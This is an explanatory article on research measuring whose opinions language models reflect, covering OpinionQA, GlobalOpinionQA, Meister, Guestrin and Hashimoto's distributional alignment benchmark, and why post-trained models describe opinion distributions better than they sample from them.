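# Nicole Meister's work on distributional alignment, and research on whose opinions language models reflect

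## How opinion surveys came to be used to test language models

Nicole Meister is a PhD student in the Stanford Natural Language Processing Group. She works on methods and evaluation tools for making deployed machine-learning models reliable and safe, according to *Nicole Meister*, a 2025 profile by Wonderfest. Her best-known work on opinions is the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), which tested whether a language model can reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, such as Republicans or women, and not only the group's most common answer.

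Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, for instance to try out a survey before paying respondents or to populate a simulated society. A survey question about gun control has no correct answer, so researchers can't score a model's answers for accuracy. They can instead compare the model's opinion distribution with that of a human group. A group's opinion distribution on a question is the share of its members who choose each option, and a model has an opinion distribution too, provided there is some way to read it out. The human distribution, estimated from a survey, serves as the reference distribution. Distributional alignment is how closely the model's distribution matches this reference.

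Most of this apparatus dates from 2023, and Hashimoto, one of Meister's two co-authors, had a hand in building it.

### Turning a poll into a test

Earlier studies of political slant in language models mostly gave the models political quizzes, or contentious statements written by other language models, and checked which side the replies resembled. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used professional polls instead. Pollsters pick topics of public interest, test the wording in advance, offer fixed options and record who gave which answer. The team took 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021, and named the collection OpinionQA. They used the individual answers to compute reference distributions for the US public as a whole and for 60 groups within it. Each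 group is defined by a single trait, such as being 65 or older, being Mormon, or having a family income below $30,000.

Reading an opinion distribution out of a model takes a few steps. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Santurkar and colleagues showed the model a question with lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and recorded the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the letters A, B, C and so on as the next token. They then exponentiated these numbers, set aside the option to refuse, and divided each by the total so that the shares summed to one:

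share of option A = e^lp(A) / (e^lp(A) + e^lp(B) + e^lp(C) + e^lp(D))

Their example is a survey question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted to answer as a Democrat, returned log-probabilities of −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two options. Exponentiating these gives the model's opinion distribution, roughly 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%.

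Reading the probabilities a model assigns to each answer letter gives the whole distribution from one query. But it relies on the substantial assumption that a model's uncertainty about the next letter can represent disagreement among people. The companies' interfaces returned only the most likely tokens, so when a letter was missing, the team used an upper bound for its probability. Models also put some of their probability on tokens that were not answer letters. On average, at least 30% fell on the letters, which the team considered enough to show that the distributions were not noise. In the weakest case, though, the calculation discards most of what the model predicted.

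To test whether a model could take on a group's views, the researchers put information about the group before the question in one of three forms. QA presents the trait as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question ("In politics today, do you consider yourself a…", answered "Democrat"). BIO states the trait in a sentence written as the respondent's self-description. PORTRAY instructs the model to answer as if it were a member of the group. Later writers usually call this persona steering.

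### Why the order of the options matters

One simple way to measure the gap between the two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares for each answer. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question and a model splits 90 to 10, the distance is 0.3. A distance of 0 means the distributions match exactly, and 1 means they don't overlap at all.

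Santurkar and colleagues rejected total variation distance because most survey options form a scale. Suppose that every human respondent chooses A, "A great deal", on a four-point scale that runs down to D, "Not at all". One model always answers B, "A fair amount", and another always answers D. Neither model ever gives the human answer, so both have a total variation distance of 1, even though B is much closer to A than D is.

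They used the 1-Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. The options become the integers 1 to *N*, and the largest possible distance is therefore *N* − 1. Alignment on a question is then

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (*N* − 1)

and the overall score is the average over questions. In the example, the model that always answers B is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The model that always answers D is three steps away and scores 0. A middle option such as "Neither", when it comes last in the list, gets the average of the other positions, and refusals stay out of the calculation because they have no place on a scale.

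The argument seems right for questions answered on a scale, but it does not apply to every dataset, since some questions have options with no natural order. Meister and colleagues later scored their own benchmark with total variation distance.

### Whose opinions the models matched

The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all from the now long-superseded GPT-3 generation. Some were base models, which had learned only to predict text from the internet. The others had gone through post-training, further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training usually includes examples of good answers and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

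When asked without a persona, no model matched the US public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was, and most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Post-training, which is meant to bring models closer to what people want, made the fit worse in OpenAI's later models. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models moved toward liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Those traits resemble the published demographics of the workers who had supplied OpenAI's feedback. Some groups, including people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers, matched poorly with every model. OpenAI had reported that almost none of its raters were over 65.

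On religion, the answers of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to those of conservatives, so a label such as "liberal" describes these models only on average.

The finding that matters most for Meister's later work is that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. To test whether the model was reproducing only a group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues compared it with an artificially sharpened version of each group's distribution, in which nearly all the weight falls on the top answer. The model matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates much better than their actual views. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A study that compared only the most common answers would have found this model highly representative of Democrats.

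Steering moved nearly every model slightly closer to the opinions of the group in the prompt. The team tested it for 22 groups on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. The improvement was similar for all groups, so models that had matched some groups' opinions less well than others continued to do so. For each question, the team kept the result from whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers, which requires already having those answers. The modest gains are therefore probably an upper estimate of what any one of these prompts would have achieved.

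Santurkar and colleagues called OpinionQA a probe and warned against treating it as a benchmark to optimize indiscriminately. A model that perfectly matched a group's opinions would also reproduce its prejudices, and one that adapted to each user's politics could deepen polarization. They also pointed out that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes in open conversation.

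### The same test across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. A few months after it appeared, a team at the AI company Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Esin Durmus, who led the team, had also worked on OpinionQA. The new dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions: 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on people's beliefs. The team tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a written list of principles.

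They again read out the probabilities of the answer letters, but scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two, averages the two discrepancies and takes the square root. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the options, so it penalizes a near miss on a scale as much as a complete miss.

In the first of three experiments, the model received the questions as written. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but much more lopsided than any population's. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which was chosen by 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. Durmus and colleagues attributed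 the Western lean to mostly English training text and mostly North American raters, which is plausible, though they did not vary either one. They did vary the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

The second experiment asked how someone from a given country would answer, for six countries. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, but they could still be far off on individual questions. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default chose "Morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, while about 31% of Russians choose it. When the prompt asked for a Russian's answer, the model's figure rose to 73.9%, moving from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. The model also favored the wrong answer, since "Morally acceptable"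 was more common among Russians, at 42.1%, and the model gave it 0.5%. It was therefore wrong even if a prompt about "someone" from Russia is read as asking for a best guess about one person, which should be lopsided. Its written explanation appealed to Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values, which supports the team's description of such outputs as cultural stereotypes.

For the third experiment, they had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. The language made little difference. The model's answers to questions in Russian were still closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to Russian opinion. In one Turkish case, the two methods produced conflicting answers. When told to answer as a Turk, the model answered that the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest,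 a view shared by 57% of Turkish respondents. When asked the same question in Turkish, its answer supported free speech.

### Three kinds of pluralism

By 2024, two datasets had shown a mismatch between models and populations, but researchers had not agreed on what purpose a good match would serve. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for building AI that serves people with differing values, distinguished three things a "pluralistic" model might do. One of its questions illustrates the differences: "Is it ok for governments to moderate public social media content?"

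A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers in a single response. It would explain, for example, that some people accept moderation to stop threats while others see a danger to free speech. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model with steerable pluralism can faithfully adopt whichever perspective the user picks, so when asked for a civil libertarian's view, it answers from civil libertarian principles. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 45% of people hold one view, 32% another and 9% a third, the model should express those views at those rates when many users ask.

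Meister's task combines steerable and distributional pluralism, since the model must take on a named group and reproduce the disagreement inside it. Sorensen and colleagues saw the need for this combination because a prompt that names a population, unlike one that names an ethical theory, still allows several faithful answers. They also disagreed with OpinionQA about the purpose of measurement, arguing that in many cases developers should try to increase a model's pluralism, not just monitor it. They cautioned that distributional pluralism, though useful for simulating surveys, is poorly suited to customer support and would reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

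They claim that standard alignment methods can reduce distributional pluralism. A base model learns to predict text, so if internet users give an answer in 30% of cases, training pushes the model toward giving it about 30% probability. Post-training doesn't push the model to match these frequencies. To test the claim, they compared base models with their post-trained counterparts on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-item personality questionnaire. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers, with the base model's figure first; a lower figure means a closer match.

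| Base model and post-trained version | US opinions | Japanese opinions | Personality items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 7B, Chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B, Chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B, Instruct | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
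| GPT-3 (davinci-002), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance grew in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality items, where the team could not confirm that the two models were a before-and-after pair. Reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause, because Alpaca and Tulu were both made by training LLaMA on example instructions, without RLHF, and one of them still moved a great deal on US opinions, while the other barely moved. The base models were not close to people either. Sorensen and colleagues put the distance between American and Japanese opinion at 0.26, which is smaller than the distance between Americans and any model in the table. They presented these results as initial support for a hypothesis. In a later lecture, *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) kept the claim and added that post-training tends to increase Overton pluralism.

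### What the early tests left out

All of this evidence on opinion distributions came from the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters. If this method distorts what a post-trained model can express, some of the reported misalignment comes from the measurement method. A researcher can also get a distribution by having the model write out a long run of simulated answers and counting them, or by asking it for the percentages.

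The prompts used to steer the models also contained little information about each group. Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. gave the model a group's name or trait but not its opinions. Sorensen et al. included sample questions with randomly chosen answers, but only to get base models to reply with a letter. None of the three teams tried including in the prompt the actual percentages of a group that chose each answer, although someone piloting a new survey will often have an older one on a similar subject.

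Politics and social values dominate the two datasets, although OpinionQA also contains questions about family, health and money. Stereotypes about groups are easiest to find on political and social topics. To test whether a model can also predict how Democrats and Republicans differ in taste, Meister and colleagues collected new data on which books people would want to read.

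## The benchmark of Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto

Meister and colleagues gave models a survey question and the name of a group, and scored how closely each model could match the share of that group choosing each answer. One example is a Pew question about how important it is to believe in God to be considered good and moral. Of the respondents, 54.8% answered "Important" and 45.2% "Not important". Comparing only the most common answers would count a model that always answers "Important" as a perfect match, even though it never gives the answer that almost half the respondents chose.

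Their score is the total variation distance between the human and model distributions, averaged over all questions and groups. Lower scores are better, although the paper calls the quantity "distributional alignment". The model that always answers "Important" would score 0.452 on the question about God.

The team preferred the total variation distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions, because the divergence can become infinite when one distribution gives an option no weight and the other gives it some. If people split 60, 35 and 5 over three options and a model predicts 60, 40 and 0, the divergence is infinite, while the total variation distance is only 0.05. This is a good reason to avoid the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it doesn't apply to the Wasserstein distance used in OpinionQA, which stays finite in such cases and also takes account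 of the order of the answers.

### Log-probabilities, sequences and stated percentages

The team compared three ways of reading out a model's distribution. The established method uses the log-probabilities of the answer letters. In the sequence method, the model writes 30 simulated answers in one response, such as "ABBBAABDD…", and the researchers count the letters. In verbalizing, the model states a percentage for each option. Unlike the first two methods, verbalizing doesn't require the model to simulate anyone's answers.

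A small experiment with a biased coin shows why the choice matters. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so a calibrated model would assign "H" exactly that probability. The log-probabilities were often far off, which ignorance can't explain because the right number was in the prompt. Sequences of 30 flips and verbalized percentages came much closer, though the verbalized result is not very informative because the model only had to repeat a number it had just read.

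The team also found that the probability of heads in GPT-4's 30-flip sequences changed from one position to the next, so a written sequence is not equivalent to 30 independent draws from one distribution.

### Steering prompts and the book data

The researchers compared a prompt that named no group, persona steering, and few-shot steering, which adds the group's real answer shares on five related questions. To choose the five, they found the ten most similar questions by comparing numerical representations of the text, then kept those whose answer distributions were most distinct. Without this second step, a model could have scored well by copying the answers to near-duplicate questions, which are common in surveys. Few-shot steering might therefore help more than the benchmark suggests when a near-duplicate question from an older survey is available.

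Two of the three datasets were smaller versions of existing ones. The team sampled 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and used six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. They also took 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree strongly. For instance, 95% of respondents in Pakistan chose "Morally unacceptable" for drinking alcohol, compared with 6% in Japan.

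The third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, was new and covers 235 books from a *New York Times* list of the best of the past two decades. The researchers recruited 346 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed each of them the author, genre and a short summary for 26 books. Participants used a four-point scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to rate how likely they were to read each book. The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

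Some of the differences are easy to guess. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats to *Redeployment*, a former Marine's stories about the Iraq war, and to *Washington's Crossing*, a history of the Revolutionary War. Democrats preferred Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*. Agreement between the two parties, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two Democrats may disagree about books nearly as often as a Democrat and a Republican do, so the low agreement need not mean the parties have different tastes.

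### What the 2024 models scored

The team tested five models, and newer ones have since overtaken them all. The table gives their scores, averaged over the three datasets and over persona and few-shot steering. Anthropic's interface did not return log-probabilities, so the Claude models have no entries in those columns. The last column gives the knowledge-to-simulation gap, which is the percentage increase in a model's error when it writes simulated answers instead of stating the percentages.

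| Model | Verbalizing | Sequence | Raw log-probabilities | Rescaled log-probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 9% |

Uniform guessing, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.363. Every model beat that score both when verbalizing and when writing sequences, but none did with raw log-probabilities.

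For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or about 21%. A small gap is not necessarily a good sign. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest gap because it was the worst of the five models at verbalizing, so its performance had less room to drop when it switched to simulating.

The paper's other simple baseline puts all the probability on the group's true most common answer. Its reported score of about 0.71 is hard to believe. By the paper's definition, this baseline should score 1 minus the top answer's share, so its reported 0.700 on the books would mean that the top answer's share averaged only 30%. With four options, answers spread that evenly could not be as far from uniform as 0.223, the paper's reported score for uniform guessing on the same books. Comparisons with this baseline are therefore best ignored.

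### How much of the gap is sampling noise?

Thirty answers are a small sample. Even a perfect simulator, drawing 30 answers from a group's true distribution, would usually miss the exact shares, and Meister and colleagues put this error at 0.115 on average. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give a formula for the expected distance between a distribution and a random sample of size *n* drawn from it:

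expected distance ≈ ½ × √(2 / (π*n*)) × Σ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of each option. With 30 draws and four equally popular options it comes to about 0.13. Lopsided questions give less, so 0.115 is about what one would expect.

Subtracting 0.115 from GPT-4's 0.278 would overcorrect, because chance sometimes moves a wrong answer closer to the truth. If the model's own error and the sampling noise are independent and both roughly bell-shaped, their squares add. GPT-4 would then score about √(0.229² + 0.115²), or 0.256, if it drew 30 answers at random from the distribution it verbalizes, so noise would account for a little over half of its gap. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives 0.313, close to its actual score of 0.318, so it may have almost no real gap. For Claude 3 Opus, it gives 0.254 against an actual 0.325, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

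These estimates are crude and assume that the model picks each letter at random. A model that had the correct shares and tracked the letters it had already produced could match every percentage to within about two points, so 0.115 is not a hard limit on the sequence method. But someone who wants simulated respondents may not mind random variation, since a sample of 30 real Democrats would also vary.

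Later work suggests that noise explains only part of such differences. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) considers a similar correction when comparing sampled answers with averaged probabilities. The correction would shrink the differences on one set of questions to roughly 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points and leave the other differences largely unchanged. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that most general-purpose models describe distributions more accurately than they simulate them.

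For models with a large gap, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using an ordinary random-number generator to draw the answers. That should work for one question at a time, but it would not by itself produce a respondent whose answers fit together across a questionnaire, because separate draws ignore how a person's opinions are related.

### The case against log-probabilities

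GPT-4's score of 0.550 with raw log-probabilities is much worse than uniform guessing, and the team attributes this partly to the model putting nearly all its probability on one or two options. They write in their discussion that models measured by log-probabilities did not reach the top ten of the ranking, but this is true only of the raw log-probabilities.

The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had recommended as a simple and often surprisingly effective way to correct overconfident networks. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to sum to one. A temperature τ above 1 flattens the distribution, so at τ = 2 a split of 90 to 10 becomes 75 to 25. Temperature scaling cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly lower than its error with sequences. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error was 0.296, close to its verbalized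 score. These two results rank fifth and eighth in the team's table.

For these two models, the log-probabilities contained much information about human opinion but were far too concentrated. Llama 3 70B was an exception, as rescaling only took it from 0.495 to 0.469. Earlier studies that relied on raw log-probabilities may have overstated how badly models matched people because of the same overconcentration, though they tested other models.

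The rescaled scores are also a best case, because Meister and colleagues picked the temperature that gave the closest match to the human answers, separately for each dataset and steering method. One number can't encode the answers to 100 questions, so the unfair advantage is small, but a researcher with no human data would have no way to choose the temperature.

Flattening also tends to pull the average answer on an ordered scale toward the middle, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out. This can make predictions worse when a group leans toward one end. Flattening isn't designed to correct a preference for options in certain positions either. Because of that problem, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) used free-text answers instead of the probabilities of the first letter.

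### Steering worked on politics and struggled on books

The effect of steering depended heavily on the subject. These are the scores of the two best models when verbalizing:

| Dataset and model | No steering | Persona | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Claude 3 Opus | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| OpinionQA, GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Books, Claude 3 Opus | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| Books, GPT-4 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 |

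Naming the group roughly halved the error on OpinionQA, but on books it raised both models' error above that of uniform guessing, which was 0.223. Few-shot steering reversed that increase but did little better than a prompt that named no group.

Few-shot steering generally beat persona steering across the datasets, though GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception in the team's main comparison, which used sequences. The size of the benefit varied. When GPT-4 was verbalizing, the examples barely helped it on OpinionQA but cut its error on GlobalOpinionQA from 0.319 to 0.237. The team's advice to use earlier survey data where it exists seems sound, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, 2026) studies the use of such data.

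Meister and colleagues conclude that steering is harder when a question touches on people's values only indirectly. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The OpinionQA questions came from a set on which groups often disagree, so information about the group can help a model more there. Pew's results are also public, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos think it plausible that they were in models' training data, whereas the book ratings were new.

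The book ratings are noisy, too. With 346 people rating 26 books each, each book received about 38 ratings. The paper's appendix gives about 18 per book for each group, but the numbers of participants imply closer to 14 for men and 23 for women. With 18 ratings and four equally popular answers, the formula above gives an expected distance of about 0.16 between the ratings and the group's true opinion. A model that perfectly predicted Democrats' true opinion of every book would still score about 0.16, while uniform guessing scores 0.223. This leaves little room to improve on guessing, and the few-shot scores of about 0.21 already fall within that range. The confidence intervals of less than 0.01 around these scores don't reveal the problem, because they show how precisely the team measured the average, and noisy reference data raises the average itself.

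This noise mostly disappears when the ratings are pooled over all 235 books, so the paper's finding about stereotypes is more reliable. Across the five models, simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% among real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. The models also portrayed Democrats as keener readers than Republicans, the stereotype the team had in mind. Few-shot steering reduced the distortion considerably. People who tried the same task showed a weaker form of the same bias.

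The human reference group here is Democrats who do paid studies on Prolific. They may read more or less than other Democrats, but only a large difference could explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

### Why beating people was not impressive

To measure how well people do the task, the team asked Prolific workers to estimate the percentages, using the same three kinds of prompt that the models received. Four people estimated the answers to each question. The comparison covers OpinionQA and the books but not GlobalOpinionQA, because the researchers doubted that their participants knew enough about other countries. People scored 0.250, and GPT-4 did better, with 0.204 by verbalizing and 0.237 with sequences. Of the five models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.259, verbalized less accurately than people.

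Meister and colleagues find this "not particularly promising", because people are bad at guessing what others think. They cite *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a survey of 2,100 US adults conducted just after the 2018 midterm elections. On average, Democrats and Republicans believed that 55% of their opponents' views were extreme, when the real figure was about 30%. Yudkin and colleagues caution that the size of this error depends on the issues and wording they chose. Such guesses are too inaccurate to replace a poll, so doing slightly better than them doesn't make a model a substitute for a survey.

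The conclusion holds, but misjudging the other side is only part of the explanation. With persona prompts on OpinionQA, participants' error was 0.297 for their own group's opinions and 0.322 for the opposite group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. On books, they were slightly better at estimating the opposite group than their own. People seem to be poor at estimating percentages even for groups they belong to, and on books they did worse than uniform guessing even when given examples.

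### What the paper kept and what it changed

Meister and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They kept the basic design of the 2023 studies, including the multiple-choice questions, the human reference distributions and the instruction to answer as a member of a group. Their main change was to test the method of reading out a model's answers, whereas earlier studies had mostly taken log-probabilities for granted. They also gave models real data about a group, covered topics beyond politics, and added a human baseline.

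Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto leave three problems for later research: why models that can state a distribution struggle to sample from it, why their log-probabilities are so poorly calibrated on this task, and how to steer a model without caricaturing the group. They acknowledge that fixed options hide much of what people think, and that models sometimes express different opinions in free text. They used multiple choice because free-text answers are harder to score and models may refuse to discuss controversial subjects at length.

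Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto warn against blindly optimizing their score. A model that is easy to steer toward a group's views could help someone produce misinformation or reinforce stereotypes. A good average can also hide poor results for particular groups, so they advise checking each group separately. They set no score at which a simulation becomes safe to use, because they think that depends too much on the context. They also worry that the benchmark might encourage people to replace human participants with models, and they intend it only for finding out what models can and cannot do.

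## Why models describe opinions better than they simulate them

Meister and colleagues asked models for 30 answers at once, but researchers who simulate survey respondents usually describe one imaginary person per prompt, collect one answer, and pool the answers from many prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this procedure in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* and found a much larger gap between describing and simulating.

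They first spelled out the distributions in the prompt, so the model didn't need to know anything about people. In one test, they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then ran the prompt 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction only changed which option the model always picked.

Across five such targets, the average total variation distance was 0.52. A model that always gave one of the most likely answers would score 0.54, so the collapse was almost complete. When GPT-4o stated the percentages and a program drew the answers, the distance was 0.03, no more than we would expect from chance in 200 draws. Stating the percentages was easy because they were already in the prompt, but it is surprising that GPT-4o failed to sample from them.

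With the 70–30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. Raising the temperature could not have fixed this, because a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17 and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The team also tried having the model reason its way to a random choice, by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if it was below 0.7. The numbers it picked were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it still answered A every time.

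### The same failure on real opinions

The team then took 100 questions with five-point scales from OpinionQA and wrote 100 personas, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party. Pooling GPT-4o's answers for these personas gave an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the team asked it once for the percentages, with no personas.

To see how much a single persona's answers varied, they repeated 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. In 57% of the pairs, the answer was the same all 50 times. One real person would probably also answer consistently, but each persona stands for many people who share the same six traits and disagree with each other, and the simulation leaves out that disagreement. Drawing the personas from the actual respondents to each question didn't help, and the error was 0.48.

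Three smaller open models showed a similar pattern. The middle column shows results for a partial remedy, discussed below, that varies the wording and the order of the options.

| Model | Pooled personas | Personas with varied prompts | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

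Description was more accurate than simulation even on questions where GPT-4o seemed to know little about public opinion. On the 25 questions it described worst, its stated percentages had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled personas, although selecting the questions this way puts description at a disadvantage.

### Is a written list a simulation?

Meister and colleagues count a written list of answers as simulation, but Jang and colleagues count it as description. On their synthetic targets, lists of 20 answers were as accurate as stated percentages, with an average error of 0.03.

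Jang and colleagues have good evidence for their classification. When they asked for a "list" of one answer, the collapse returned in full, and with 20 answers it almost disappeared. The lists were also nearly identical from one call to the next, even in the order of the answers. For a fair coin, GPT-4o tended to alternate heads and tails. It was laying out a sequence with the right proportions, which is closer to describing a distribution than to simulating 20 flips.

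The two teams therefore measure different gaps. Meister and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could have used log-probabilities instead of lists, which would have been closer to the one-answer-per-call procedure. By that definition, GPT-4's gap in their benchmark would be about 140% rather than 21%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o in the OpinionQA experiment is about 110%.

Lists were less accurate than percentages in the 2024 benchmark but equally accurate on the synthetic targets, and it is unclear why. One likely reason is that the synthetic prompts supplied the shares. The coin test by Meister and colleagues also supplied them, and lists did well there too. With a real survey question, the model has to work out the shares while writing the list. If this explanation is right, having the model state the percentages first should close much of the gap.

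### What post-training does to sampling

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on the five synthetic targets. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin.

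OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training, shows where the damage builds up:

| Stage of training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

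Results for Qwen2.5-Coder suggest that not all further training has this effect. Its developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens without teaching it to follow instructions, and the resulting model's error was 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

A weakness of the main comparison is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none. Another experiment removes this difference by keeping the prompt fixed. The team calculated how post-training had changed each of the model's weights, then added different proportions of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is strong evidence that post-training itself causes much of the collapse, at least in models of this size and on these artificial tasks. It doesn't show which part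 of post-training is responsible, because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before.

The collapse also appeared in five newer or larger post-trained models, though to different degrees. The average error over the five targets was 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers during training. People tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, so a model trained to please them learns to favor typical answers. Among answers that are equally good, their theory predicts

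new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the base model. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above one and the most likely answers become even more likely. With γ = 5, for example, a 60–40 split becomes 88–12. To check that the preference exists, the team estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

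The preference for typical text seems real, but it can't be the main cause in every model. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference ratings, yet OLMo-2's error rose at that stage, and Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Zhang and colleagues also had successive versions of the Tulu 3 model write poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so most of the loss came before the model was trained on any preference data.

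The formula also implies that temperature scaling should undo the sharpening. But scaling did little for Llama 3 70B in the 2024 benchmark, so something besides uniform sharpening must be involved for that model.

### Using descriptions to get varied answers

Zhang and colleagues used this asymmetry to design a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. They argue that a post-trained model still gives the most typical response to any request, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is itself varied. On the Tulu 3 poems, the method kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after DPO, compared with 24% for direct requests.

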